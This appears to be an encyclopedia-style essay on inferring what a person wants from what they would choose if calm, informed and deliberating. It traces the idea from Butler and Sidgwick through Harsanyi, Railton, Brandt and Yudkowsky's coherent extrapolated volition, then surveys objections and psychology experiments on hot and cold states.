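# Inferring what a person wants by asking what they would choose if calm, informed and deliberating

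## Decision, volition and the imagined chooser

People often choose against their own aims because they lack a fact, are upset, or are in a hurry. One proposed remedy is to ask what they would choose if calm, well informed and thinking carefully, and to treat the answer as what they really want. Philosophers have developed the idea mainly as an account of what is good for someone. Medicine and law apply a version of it to patients who cannot decide for themselves, and some AI researchers have proposed it as a goal for machines that act on people's behalf.

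The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, illustrates the idea with a man called Fred. Fred faces two boxes, exactly one of which holds a diamond. He wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. Taking box A is Fred's decision. Yudkowsky reserves the word volition for the sense in which Fred wants box B, even while he is asking for the other one. A helper who knows where the diamond is and hands over box A has done what Fred asked, but has hardly helped him. Yudkowsky states the trouble in four ways:

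1. Fred was disappointed on opening box A and would have been happier opening box B.
2. Fred will predictably look back on choosing A and wish he had chosen B, whereas he would be satisfied with having chosen B.
3. Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and picked A only because he guessed that A was that box.
4. If Fred had known which box held the diamond, he would have chosen B.

The four statements make different claims, though they can look like the same complaint because they all favour box B. Disappointment is how Fred feels, and regret is his later judgment of a choice he has already made. The remark about the box with the diamond in it describes something Fred wants now, and it requires no imaginary Fred. Only the last statement is about what Fred would choose if his knowledge were different.

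That last statement is a counterfactual, a conditional whose if-clause describes something that did not happen. The usual way to judge one is to imagine the world changed just enough to make the if-clause true, then work out what follows. Nobody can watch Fred choose with knowledge he never had, so any answer relies on some theory of how his choices depend on his beliefs.

The four complaints do not always apply together. A woman may ask for a diagnosis that she knows will make her unhappy, and keep asking no matter how much anyone tells her about it. Regret can fail as a test because, as Henry Sidgwick pointed out in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), some conduct alters what people desire. A man may never regret his choices and still live until death as a contented pig, "when he might have been something better". Sidgwick therefore based the hypothetical judgment on the person as he is now, before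 the choice.

A helper who knows Fred's volition must still decide what to do about it. Yudkowsky's helper could advise Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside, hand him box B unasked, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him make the mistake and learn to choose more carefully. Fred might reasonably welcome some of these and resent others.

### The general form

In general, S's volition on question Q is what S would choose about Q under conditions C. In the diamond case, S is Fred, Q is which box to take, and C adds one fact to what Fred believes. The answer seems obvious because nothing else about Fred changes. In harder cases, four parts of the formula must be specified before it gives an answer.

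A volition belongs to a person at a particular time, since Fred at twenty and Fred at sixty may want different things even if they knew the same facts. Anyone who changes Fred too much is also no longer consulting Fred. Yudkowsky imagines him as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks him what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of education to answer, and Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of the people he might become on the way. Yudkowsky calls this gap between today's Fred and the Fred who could answer "distance". The distance is short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained the answer to him, as with box B. It is medium if he would need long education and argument first, and long if he would find the answer incomprehensible.

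The conditions, meaning the imagined changes to the actual person, can also vary. "Well informed" could mean knowing where the diamond is, knowing every fact that bears on the choice, or knowing what each outcome would be like to live through. "Calm" and "deliberating" have a similar range of meanings.

The question also has to be chosen carefully. In an example from an article on LessWrong, a forum for writing on rationality and AI, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. The friend may well still prefer orange juice, but the question a helper has to settle is what to bring back from this refrigerator, and the answer to that is probably lemonade.

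The last thing to specify is whose situation the imagined chooser is judging. The informed Fred could pick a box for himself, or he could say which box he wants the ignorant Fred to receive. He would choose box B either way. The two choices differ when the person's ignorance is part of the problem, as crazy88 and a co-author noted in a forum post comparing Yudkowsky's proposal with moral philosophy. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of the same person already knows them and has no reason to look.

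### From Butler's cool hour to Yudkowsky

The link between calm and self-knowledge is older than the formula. In *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726), Joseph Butler conceded that "when we sit down in a cool hour" we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will serve our happiness, or at least not damage it. He was addressing listeners who prized self-interest, in a sermon on loving one's neighbour, and was not defining what anybody wants. He contributed to the later idea by contrasting a cool regard for one's own interest with the particular passions, which he thought people commonly follow to their own ruin.

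Sidgwick began with Hobbes's view that a man's good is whatever he desires, and found it too crude. People drink champagne that they know will disagree with them, because the bad effects "though fore-seen are not fore-felt", and things they badly wanted often disappoint them. He arrived at a definition on which a man's overall good is whatever he would now desire and pursue if he could accurately foresee where each available course of action would lead and adequately imagine the results. This definition involves only actual or hypothetical facts, with no separate judgment of value. Later writers often trace the whole tradition to this passage, though Sidgwick was less committed to the definition than that suggests. He thought it "somewhat paradoxical" to claim that people ordinarily mean anything so elaborate, and found it closer to common sense to accept Butler's view that the calm desire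 for one's own good has authority, and so carries an implicit dictate of reason.

John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1982), wanted such a definition for a different reason. He was an economist and a utilitarian who measured the social good by people's preferences, and he held that the only ultimate test of what is good for someone is that person's own wants. He still needed a way to call some wants irrational, so he distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong passing emotion. A person's true preferences are the ones he would hold if he knew every relevant fact, reasoned as carefully as possible, and was in "a state of mind most conducive to rational choice". Each condition removes one of the faults, and together they closely match "informed, deliberating and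 calm".

In his 1986 paper *Moral Realism*, the philosopher Peter Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full information about his body, psychology, capacities, circumstances and history, including the laws that govern them. A becomes A+, who has complete and vivid knowledge and makes no errors in choosing means to ends. A+ then considers what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were in A's place. In Railton's example, Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk, but he is dehydrated and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want himself, in Lonnie's position, to want clear liquids instead.

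Harsanyi and Railton are often cited together, but their wording differs in important ways. Harsanyi limits the information to what is relevant, while Railton's A+ has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings. Harsanyi requires careful reasoning, which an ordinary person could at least approximate, while Railton grants A+ powers that no human has. Harsanyi separately requires a suitable state of mind. Railton does not, so an angry A+ would seem to qualify as long as the anger impaired neither his knowledge nor his reasoning about means. Railton also specifies that A+ is judging A's situation, whereas Harsanyi refers only to the preferences the person "would have" and leaves open whether they concern his improved circumstances or his real ones.

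Railton and Harsanyi both allow that a cruel person's idealised self may still be cruel. Railton accepts that some people may have objective interests in things the rest of us find wrong or repulsive. Harsanyi excludes sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his calculation of social utility, but he does so as a further step, and concedes that these may be among a person's true preferences.

Yudkowsky's version adds personal growth. He imagines what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Arbital's later article, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces the changes for an individual to knowing more, considering more arguments, and knowing themselves better, with some increase in self-control. It doesn't list calm separately, but includes it mainly through self-control.

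### Three uses

The imagined chooser was first used in theories of a person's good, which are still debated. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) is a recent example. But what is good for a person is not quite the same subject as what the person wants. Sidgwick deliberately restricted his definition to what a man desires for himself, whereas volition also includes what he desires for others. A woman who would give a kidney to a stranger, after long thought and with full knowledge of the risks, has a volition to give it, whether or not giving it is good for her.

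The corresponding rule in medicine and law is substituted judgment, which requires someone deciding for an incapacitated patient to decide as the patient would have if competent. Its idealising conditions are much more modest than Railton's. A daughter deciding about surgery for her unconscious father tries to imagine him as he was, with his opinions and perhaps his prejudices, and asks what he would choose if he knew the medical facts. Nobody expects her to work out what he would think with unlimited powers of reasoning.

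AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, needs the idea because a powerful system that follows instructions literally will give Fred box A. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a genie, and advises anyone who finds a genie's bottle to lock it away unless the genie considers a person's volition as well as their decisions.

His proposal for the largest case is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. A very powerful AI would work out what human beings would want if they knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, and would act where those extrapolated wishes agree. It would refrain from guessing where they were too unpredictable (Yudkowsky's term is spread) or contradictory (muddle). He meant CEV as a starting procedure, which people's extrapolated wishes could then revise or replace, and he warned that he might abandon the whole idea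 within a year. Arbital's article recommends it only for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI to complicated goals, so not for a first attempt. A system may have to work out each individual's volition, at least in part, before it can combine the volitions of all humanity. crazy88 and their co-author call this step Personal CEV, and it is the subject here, while combining many people's volitions is a separate problem.

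### Evidence of a volition, or its definition

The word "is" in the general form, "S's volition is what S would choose under conditions C", is ambiguous. On the evidential reading, S already has a volition and the hypothetical choice is good evidence of it, as a thermometer reading is evidence of a temperature. On the defining reading, having the volition consists in being someone who would choose that way under those conditions, and there is no further fact for the choice to be evidence of.

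The example of Fred and the diamond fits the evidential reading. An informed Fred would choose box B because Fred already wants the diamond and the diamond is in that box. Railton insists on the same order of explanation. He holds that clear liquids are in Lonnie's interest because of facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings, not because of what Lonnie-Plus wishes. He compares this to a perfectly informed person who puts the probability of a certain rate of radioactive decay at one fifth. The physics explains the person's judgment, but the judgment doesn't explain the physics.

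Crazy88 and their co-author nevertheless class Railton among the theorists who try to define what it is for something to be of value to someone, and contrast such theories with Personal CEV, which they treat as a technique for finding out what is of value to someone. Their classification has some merit, because Railton ties a person's good to A+'s verdict in every case and identifies the relevant facts as those A+ would rely on in reaching it. But he denies that the verdict explains why something is good for the person.

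Some people openly accept the defining reading. According to the LessWrong article, insofar as people mean anything when they ask what is right, they are asking what would result from extrapolating their present decision-making through more knowledge, more argument and more self-understanding. The article is about "right" rather than "want", but volition could be defined the same way. People can still be mistaken about the result, because nobody can carry out the extrapolation in full. The result is also fixed by the person's actual mind at a given moment, so a pill that made someone want to kill would not make killing right.

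Yudkowsky's 2004 text gives some support both to the view that volition is a fact about a person and to the view that it is whatever a definition produces. He remarks that anyone can call a process "volition-extrapolating", even one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves, but that the name would not make it so. That suggests there is something about Fred for the process to get right. Elsewhere he says the hard part is making sure that "our volition, as defined, is what we intuitively want", which treats volition as the output of a definition but still checks it against what we intuitively want.

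How damaging an objection is depends on which reading is chosen. Suppose that two equally good ways of informing Fred lead him to opposite choices. On the evidential reading, the test has failed to settle the question, but Fred may still have a definite volition. On the defining reading, he has no single volition on that question. Or suppose that informing Fred changes his tastes. Railton acknowledges that giving someone the knowledge and abilities of A+ may disturb the psychology being studied, and compares this to how merely asking people about their preferences can shift them. An investigator who takes the evidential reading can try to correct for the disturbance. Someone who takes the defining reading can only rewrite the conditions, because whatever the idealised Fred chooses under them counts as Fred's volition. This is also why crazy88 and their co-author think that some objections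 that would defeat a definition do not defeat Personal CEV. A definition has to give a plausible and unambiguous answer in every case, while a method of finding out need only be accurate enough for its purpose.

The evidential reading also has a problem, since its defenders must explain what the counterfactual choice is evidence of. In the diamond case, they can point to a want that Fred already has. The hunter-gatherer Fred has a few wants that bear on artificial intelligence (Yudkowsky is sure he would not want an AI that covered the solar system in paperclips), but it is doubtful that anything in his present mind corresponds to a preference between two detailed designs. A defender of the defining reading can still say that he has a volition about them, if his education would lead him to a definite answer. But that volition then depends entirely on the choice of education, and Fred has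 no prior want that could settle which education is the right one.

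## What counts as well informed

Nearly everyone who asks the counterfactual question gives the imagined chooser more knowledge than the actual person has. They disagree about how much more, and the amount can change the answer. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, begins with cases where knowledge seems obviously to help. A thirsty man no longer wants to drink from a glass once he learns that it holds poison. An onlooker who wants to see a man hanged stops wanting it on learning that the man is the defence attorney, not the accused. A philosopher who would like to become a lifeguard wants it less when he learns that lifeguards earn less than philosophers. Loeb goes on to attack the theories that such cases inspire, but the lifeguard example is still useful for comparing four standards of being well informed, each more demanding than the last.

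### Four standards

The least demanding standard requires only that a person's false beliefs about how to reach their aim be corrected. If the philosopher wants to change jobs only because he wants more money, one fact about wages can correct his false belief about how to get it. The same standard settles the case of Fred and the diamond. Hardly anyone objects to it, because the person's aim stays fixed. It doesn't help with someone who has no settled aim, or who has two conflicting aims and no idea how to weigh them.

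The American ethicist Richard Brandt went further in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) and wanted people to consider all the available information relevant to a desire. By this he meant what the science of their own day accepts, what publicly accessible evidence supports, and the principles of logic. On this standard, the philosopher would have to look into seasonal contracts, accident rates and the testimony of people who have spent ten years in the job.

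Brandt also specified how the person should take in the information. He called the procedure cognitive psychotherapy, though it is not a clinical treatment. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment, to see whether the desire survives. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, lists what Brandt excluded from the procedure: the influence of someone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation. Brandt thought any of these could bring in values from outside, and he wanted only facts and logic to affect the desire.

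The procedure can change what a person wants as well as correct their beliefs about how to get it. Brandt applied it to intrinsic desires and aversions, which concern things for their own sake, and counted them as rational if they would survive it. He thought that some of them come from accidents of learning. For example, a boy bitten by one dog may grow into a man who dislikes all dogs. If he repeatedly and vividly pictured how seldom dogs bite, the dislike might fade, and Brandt would then class it as irrational.

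Surviving reflection is a weak test, however, because some desires form so early and so firmly that no amount of reflection shifts them. Brandt accepted that these count as rational. Sennett points out that they would include the desires of a compulsive eater who knows the danger well and of an alcoholic who keeps drinking after losing his family, job and friends, and suggests a third class for desires that facts don't affect. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* makes a related criticism, that Brandt's test separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones rather than rational desires from irrational ones. The alcoholic is the more troubling case for anyone trying to infer a volition, because he isn't drinking out of ignorance and might still be glad to lose the desire.

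Brandt's limit to the science of the day also makes a person's good depend on the date, which Loeb finds implausible. A patient in 1750 who asked his doctor to bleed him might have kept asking after considering everything then known. His request would then pass Brandt's test, and the same request would fail it today, although bleeding was just as harmful in 1750. Harsanyi avoids this by requiring every relevant fact, not just the available ones. The philosopher's idealised self would then know things that nobody could have told him, such as that the beach will close in three years or that the sun will give him skin cancer. But no real person could meet this third standard, whereas someone could follow Brandt's procedure at least roughly.

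Someone can know every relevant fact and still fail to imagine vividly what those facts mean. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a man who knows that giving $10,000 to a malaria charity would probably save several lives, but who is inclined to spend it on a grand piano. If he pictured more vividly what saving those lives means, or saw it happen, he would want to give the money away, even without learning any new fact about the charity. In his part of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if people would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he took to be the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. A man may think he values a life without law, loyalty or love, but on this view his opinion counts for little until he can imagine living it.

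Lewis requires the person not only to dwell on the facts vividly, as Brandt does, but to grasp what it would be like to have the thing. The philosopher would have to imagine the boredom of an empty beach in October and the moment of pulling a drowned child from the water. Railton's A+ has complete and vivid knowledge, which covers both the facts and what the experience would be like. Most of the published objections concern that combination.

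### Deciding which facts are relevant

The idealised self should have to know only the relevant facts, or it would have to learn the number of grains of sand on the lifeguard's beach. The natural definition of a relevant fact, one that bears on something the person values, makes the method circular. A helper would need to know what the person values in order to select the facts, and that is what the imagined choice was meant to reveal. In *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, Baker makes this point about theories that explain people's reasons for acting by what an ideally informed self would do. He writes that such theories cannot describe the ideal self's knowledge in terms of relevance, "on pain of circularity".

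Defining relevant information by its effects avoids the circle. Brandt counts information as relevant if having it in mind would change what the person wants, and the philosopher Michael Smith at first used a similar test, which he took from Bernard Williams. A psychologist could in principle apply such a test without any opinion about what people ought to care about. But facts can change desires in ways unrelated to their bearing on the choice. For example, a man might stop wanting to be a lifeguard after learning that the boy who bullied him at school once had the job.

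The remaining option is to have the idealised self know everything. Baker argues that such a self could not choose at all. It would know what it was going to do next, and it could predict this from the state of its brain before considering any reasons. Nobody who is already certain, on such grounds, that they will do something can rationally deliberate about whether to do it. A perfectly rational, all-knowing agent would therefore have nothing to deliberate about, and Baker holds that a being that cannot deliberate is not an agent.

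He argues only against theories that explain all practical reasons in this way, and takes no position on narrower ones such as Railton's account of a person's good. A helper who only wants to know which box Fred would choose can imagine a Fred who is given no forecast of his own choice. But to get an answer this way, the helper has to treat one class of facts as irrelevant.

### Comparing whole lives

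Some choices shape the person who will live with the result. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, mentions the choice between a secular and a religious life, and between a life in the arts and one in business. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, a philosopher must choose between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and would come to prefer whichever life he took up. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the attempt to base well-being on fully informed preferences is "unworkable". His argument runs roughly as follows:

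1. How good a life is for someone depends on how she would rank it against her other possible lives if she were fully informed about all of them.
2. Being fully informed about a life includes knowing what it would be like to live it.
3. To rank the lives correctly, she must bring all this knowledge together in a single viewpoint and judge from there.
4. She can get the knowledge only from reports of the lives or by experiencing them herself.
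5. Reports cannot convey what some of the lives are like.
6. If she experiences the lives one after another and remembers them, her memories distort the later ones.
7. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she makes several judgements from several viewpoints.
8. So there is no single viewpoint from which she could rank them all.

In what Sobel calls the report model, the idealised self learns about each life from an accurate description and otherwise stays much as she is. A woman with no religious feeling could read everything that nuns have written about prayer and still not know what forty years of it would be like for a believer. Readers understand descriptions of experience by drawing on what they have already felt, and for some lives the idealised self has felt nothing similar enough to draw on.

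The experiential model has her live each life instead. In its serial version, she lives them in turn and keeps her memories. But much of what a life is like depends on what the person living it does not know. As Baker summarises the objection, a fully informed agent could not know what it is like to be surprised or to have a novel experience. A farmer may be content with the only valley he has ever seen, but someone who remembers being a diplomat and a film star might work the same farm and never feel that contentment.

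In the amnesia version, she loses her memories before each new life begins, so she lives the farmer's life as the farmer would. Her verdicts then come from what are in effect different people, and they may conflict. For example, the nun may rank life in the convent first, while the soldier prefers life in the regiment. Restoring all her memories at the end does not obviously resolve the conflict, because she would recall every life with one particular set of sensibilities. She must remember the nun's devotion either as a devout person or as someone who is no longer devout.

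Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), adds that the limitations that full information removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Murphy compares Sobel's point to the complaint that the imaginary choosers in John Rawls's theory of justice are too abstracted from the circumstances that make decisions possible.

Rosati reaches a similar conclusion by considering personality. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains the reasoning with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Unlike choosing an ice cream, this choice determines which sensibilities a person will cultivate and which she will stifle. A normal person can fully appreciate either life only if she is already a certain sort of person. An adviser able to appreciate both would have to be so "chameleon-like" that she had no personality of her own, and so no basis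 for preferring one life to the other. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that one is impossible.

Both arguments require one viewpoint that takes in everything, and this is their most doubtful step. A defender can reply that a judge can know how strong a life's appeal is without feeling it, just as a doctor can rank two pains without having suffered either. This reply works better for pain than for prayer, because believers and unbelievers disagree about whether prayer is worth experiencing at all.

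### The same facts in different forms

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, raises a difficulty that applies even to one fact and one small choice. The informed person in Brandt's definition has to represent the facts to herself in some form, such as words, numbers, pictures or a story, and the form affects how strongly the facts move her. A patient may agree to an operation when told that ninety in a hundred people survive it, but refuse when told that ten in a hundred die, although the two statements are equivalent. Asking for the most vivid representation does not settle which to use, because a survivor's story and a widow's story can be equally vivid. If the patient wants the operation under one description but not under another, the facts alone do not determine what she would want if informed.

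In *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Campbell (2006) describes Jackie, who thinks her life a great success, mainly because of her marriage, and does not know that her husband has been having an affair with her sister for many years. She sees a film about a woman in exactly her position and judges that woman's life very pitiable. Later that day she discovers the affair. Campbell suggests that she may now find her own life less good than she had thought, but not pitiable, because she notices friendships, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued. Perhaps the film made her judge coldly and hastily, or perhaps the discovery has made her defensive. Both times she knows about the affair in the life she is judging, and Campbell treats the question of which judgement is more authentic as difficult.

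The idealised self could consider the facts presented in every reasonable way. Somebody must then decide which ways are reasonable, and the order of presentation may also affect the choice.

### True information that distorts

Allan Gibbard, another critic of the full-information approach, imagines someone who enjoys eating with friends. This person could dwell, vividly and repeatedly, on what is going on in his friends' digestive systems as they eat. Everything he pictures is true, and it may well put him off dining in company. The information is available, it affects what he wants, and nobody is using prestige or rewards to influence him. Brandt's test therefore seems to class his wish to dine with friends as irrational, which is hard to believe.

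A man disgusted by thinking about intestines at dinner would have learned nothing about whether his friends' company was worth having, even if his disgust never faded. Brandt could reply that disgust wears off, as it does for medical students, or that dinner is not a suitable time to think about intestines, but neither reply addresses this problem.

Revulsion also changes the mind of a woman who stops wanting meat after watching film from a slaughterhouse, yet many people would say that she has taken in something important about what she was eating. To tell her case from the diner's, a helper needs to know that she cares about the suffering of animals in a way that the diner does not care about digestion, which is the sort of knowledge the method was meant to supply.

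Acquaintance with an option can also distort a person's judgment of it. Carlsmith imagines a bliss-inducing machine whose users regularly come to regard using it as the highest good. A man who now cares more about other things would change his mind too if he tried it. By Lewis's standard, he does not know what he is refusing. But a session might teach him how good the experience is, or it might addict him, and he would feel equally convinced either way. Addiction could change his mind even if no one were trying to manipulate him.

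### A fully informed self too alien to understand

Loeb objects that learning enough to be fully informed could take many lifetimes, and that the laws of human psychology make a person who had done so impossible. Carlsmith imagines such a being anyway. He calls it "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a computationally optimal brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines, which compute something that ordinary Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is kind of like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and admits that it is probably not conscious. He also warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake.

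Galaxy Joe is what Yudkowsky would call a long distance from the ordinary Joe. The ordinary Joe would agree with galaxy Joe if he went through the same enhancement, but he might also come to want strange things after a blow to the head. His future agreement therefore shows little unless he already has grounds to trust the process. Carlsmith contrasts Joe with a robot whose goal is written in a readable part of its program. Its builders could make it more intelligent and check that the goal had stayed the same. Human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and ways of thinking, so there is no separate goal to hold fixed, and Carlsmith wonders whether there is any fact about whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone wrong.

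In Rosati's other argument, a much smaller change can cause a similar estrangement. She holds that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. In Norlin's illustration, a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much discomfort this causes them, her informed self must empathise with them, and may then want her to stop. If the actual woman lacks empathy, that wish may move her no more than someone who hates chocolate would be moved by the wishes of an imaginary self obsessed with it.

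Norlin leaves it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their informed selves wanted. Beaulieu (1997) defends full information by treating a person's ideals as part of her motivations, even where they conflict with her other desires. On this view, the blunt woman has a reason to listen to her informed self if she would like to be kinder, but not if she is happy as she is.

### Asking for less than full information

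Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only if the person must know everything about her options. Even Rosati might accept an account that required only what the person is capable of knowing. She writes of "ordinary optimal conditions" in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a similar limit in Railton's theory, because what the informed self could reasonably want the actual person to want depends on what information it could reliably convey to that person.

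If a person needs only the information relevant to the choice at hand, the theory no longer requires galaxy Joe, the all-knowing agent who cannot deliberate, or many lifetimes of study. Lonnie needs to know about dehydration, but not what it is like to be a nun. This restriction does little to answer Velleman's and Gibbard's objections, which rely on only one or two ordinary facts. It also fails when the choice is between whole lives, as it is for a woman thinking of entering a convent. And if "capable of knowing" means capable in the person's own century, the informed patient of 1750 would again choose to be bled.

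Sobel's argument is much weaker if the informed self may leave some pairs of lives unranked. A woman can be sure that she would prefer the convent to a life of constant pain in prison, but be unable to rank the convent against the regiment. The ordinary idea of wanting doesn't require a complete ranking, just as the idea of baldness doesn't require an exact number of hairs. Campbell's model compares the experience of different lives two at a time, and is meant to produce a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise.

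The same tolerance offers an answer to Velleman, since a helper could count only those preferences that stay the same under every reasonable way of presenting the facts. The helper could then answer fewer questions about what a person wants. Someone who would dine with his friends after one description of the evening, but stay at home after another, would have no volition about dinner, even if he had been looking forward to it all week.

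A helper can also try to make a person better informed without defining what it would mean to be fully informed. Loeb's opening cases compare a person before and after learning one fact, and we can tell which is better informed without imagining an all-knowing self. A helper who works this way can stop while the person still follows the explanation. This avoids Baker's objection, Sobel's and Rosati's arguments about comparing every life, and galaxy Joe. But Loeb warns that judgements may change again with more information, so a person who knows a little more may be no closer to what he would eventually want. For example, the philosopher who gives up the lifeguard plan because of the wages may return to it when he hears that his department is about to close.

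One remedy is to let the person decide which facts to take in. This handles Gibbard's example, since Fred would gladly hear where the diamond is and the diner would decline a description of his friends' intestines. But a smoker may decline to hear about his lungs for much the same reason as the diner, because it would spoil a pleasure. If the helper respects that refusal, it has to imagine the smoker choosing without the fact most likely to change his choice.

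## What counts as calm

A smoker can know exactly what cigarettes do to his lungs and still light one because he is craving it. Most versions of the counterfactual question therefore ask for a chooser who is calm as well as informed. But "calm" can mean at least three things. It can mean free of states such as hunger, panic or craving that pass within an hour or a day, free of strong emotion altogether, or free only of the emotions a person wishes he did not have and does not want to act on. Harsanyi blamed some mistaken preferences on strong passing emotion, but did not separate the strength of an emotion from its duration.

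### Ernesto's hand and Fred's hatred

Carlsmith imagines a man called Ernesto, whose hand is stuck under a boulder. He will die unless he cuts the hand off, and he really doesn't want to. Carlsmith suggests that Ernesto would want himself to do it if he could reflect dispassionately. That seems right, but it depends on which feelings he would have to set aside to count as dispassionate.

If calming Ernesto takes away only his panic, he can see that he would rather lose a hand than die, and he chooses to cut it off. If it takes away all strong emotion, he loses his horror of the knife, but also his fear of death and his love for the people at home. He can still work out that he will die unless he cuts, but it is unclear why he would care. A defender could say that his preference for living is settled and doesn't need strong feeling behind it. That may be true, but he probably formed that preference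 by caring strongly about things for years.

If being calm takes away only the feelings Ernesto disowns, then what he would choose depends on how he sees his horror. He probably sees it as an obstacle, as people often see their fear of injections, and would choose to cut. Another man under the same boulder might sincerely see the horror as a proper response to mutilation and prefer to die whole.

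The three meanings conflict more sharply in one of Yudkowsky's examples. Fred decides to kill Steve, and says Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's real motive is hatred and that the rest is rationalisation. But Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. His wish to be free of hatred would grow even after he learned that such beings are a myth. With less hatred, he would reject the plan and be horrified that he had made it. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve. He calls this a medium-distance volition, but suspects that people would consider the distance short if they were used to modifying their own minds.

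Suppose that Fred has hated Steve for ten years and plans to kill him. Waiting for Fred's passing states to subside would not end the plan, because he could still want to kill Steve when rested and fed. Removing all strong emotion would end the plan, but it would also remove Fred's horror at it. Removing only the emotions he disowns would end the plan and leave the horror, but only because Fred disowns his hatred. If he had thought about his hatred and approved of it, killing Steve could still be part of his volition.

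If Fred changed his mind once his hatred had diminished, that alone would prove little. If a mother's love for her son diminished, she might be appalled at how much money she had spent on him, but nobody would conclude that she had never really wanted to help him. Fred's case is different because he already wants to stop hating, whereas the mother doesn't want to stop loving her son. So Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to start with whether Fred wants a given desire included in his volition. He also doesn't treat strong emotion in general as interference. When he describes combining many people's wishes, he gives a wish more weight if the person holds it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy.

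### Experiments on hot and cold states

Psychologists describe hunger, craving, pain and fear as "hot" states, and their absence as "cold". In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested whether a hot state affects what people choose for a later time, when the state will have passed. They asked 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam to choose a free snack to receive a week later. Some chose straight after lunch, when most people are full, and others late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. Everyone knew which of those two times the snack would arrive. The options were healthy (apples and bananas) or unhealthy (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts).

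Read and van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack that they would receive a week later. Among people whose snack would arrive after lunch, 26 per cent of those who chose when full picked something unhealthy, compared with about 44 per cent of those who chose when hungry. For late-afternoon delivery, the figures were about 56 and 78 per cent. Being hungry when choosing therefore added roughly 20 percentage points, although that hunger would be irrelevant by the time the snack came. People did allow for how hungry they would be in a week, but not enough. They were tested at different times of day to vary their hunger, so tiredness may account for some of the effect.

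A week later, the researchers returned and let everyone choose again. Of those who had picked fruit, 82 per cent of the hungry people and roughly two-thirds of the full ones now took an unhealthy snack. Hardly anyone switched the other way. Hunger cannot explain why people who were full both times changed their minds. Read and van Leeuwen think that people give extra weight to immediate pleasures, and compare the participants to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. So even if a helper waits until someone is no longer hungry, that person may still want fruit for next week and chocolate now.

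The economist George Loewenstein calls the failure to imagine oneself in a different state an empathy gap. *Changing Places*, a 2013 review by Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues, describes many cases in which people in a cold state underestimate a hot one. In one study, people at a university gym read about hikers lost without food or water. Of those about to exercise, 61 per cent thought that in the hikers' place they would find thirst more unpleasant than hunger, compared with 92 per cent of those who had just exercised. Their predictions about the hikers shifted by the same amount, from 57 to 88 per cent, which suggests that a comfortable helper may misjudge a suffering person in the same way. In another study, heroin addicts who had just received a maintenance dose placed less value on an extra dose, to be received five days later, than addicts who were still waiting for their maintenance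 dose.

The gap appears to be about equally large in both directions, at least for food. In *Symmetry in Cold-to-Hot and Hot-to-Cold Valuation Gaps*, Fisher and Rangel (2013) had people bid on snacks. Hungry people bid 20 cents too much for a snack they would eat when full, and full people bid 19 cents too little for one they would eat when hungry. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Estimates of Food Value Run "Hot" and "Cold"*, the errors came from how tasty people expected the food to be and how much weight they gave to taste. Correcting for hunger here is like telling Fred where the diamond is, because the hungry bidder has wrongly predicted how much he will enjoy the snack.

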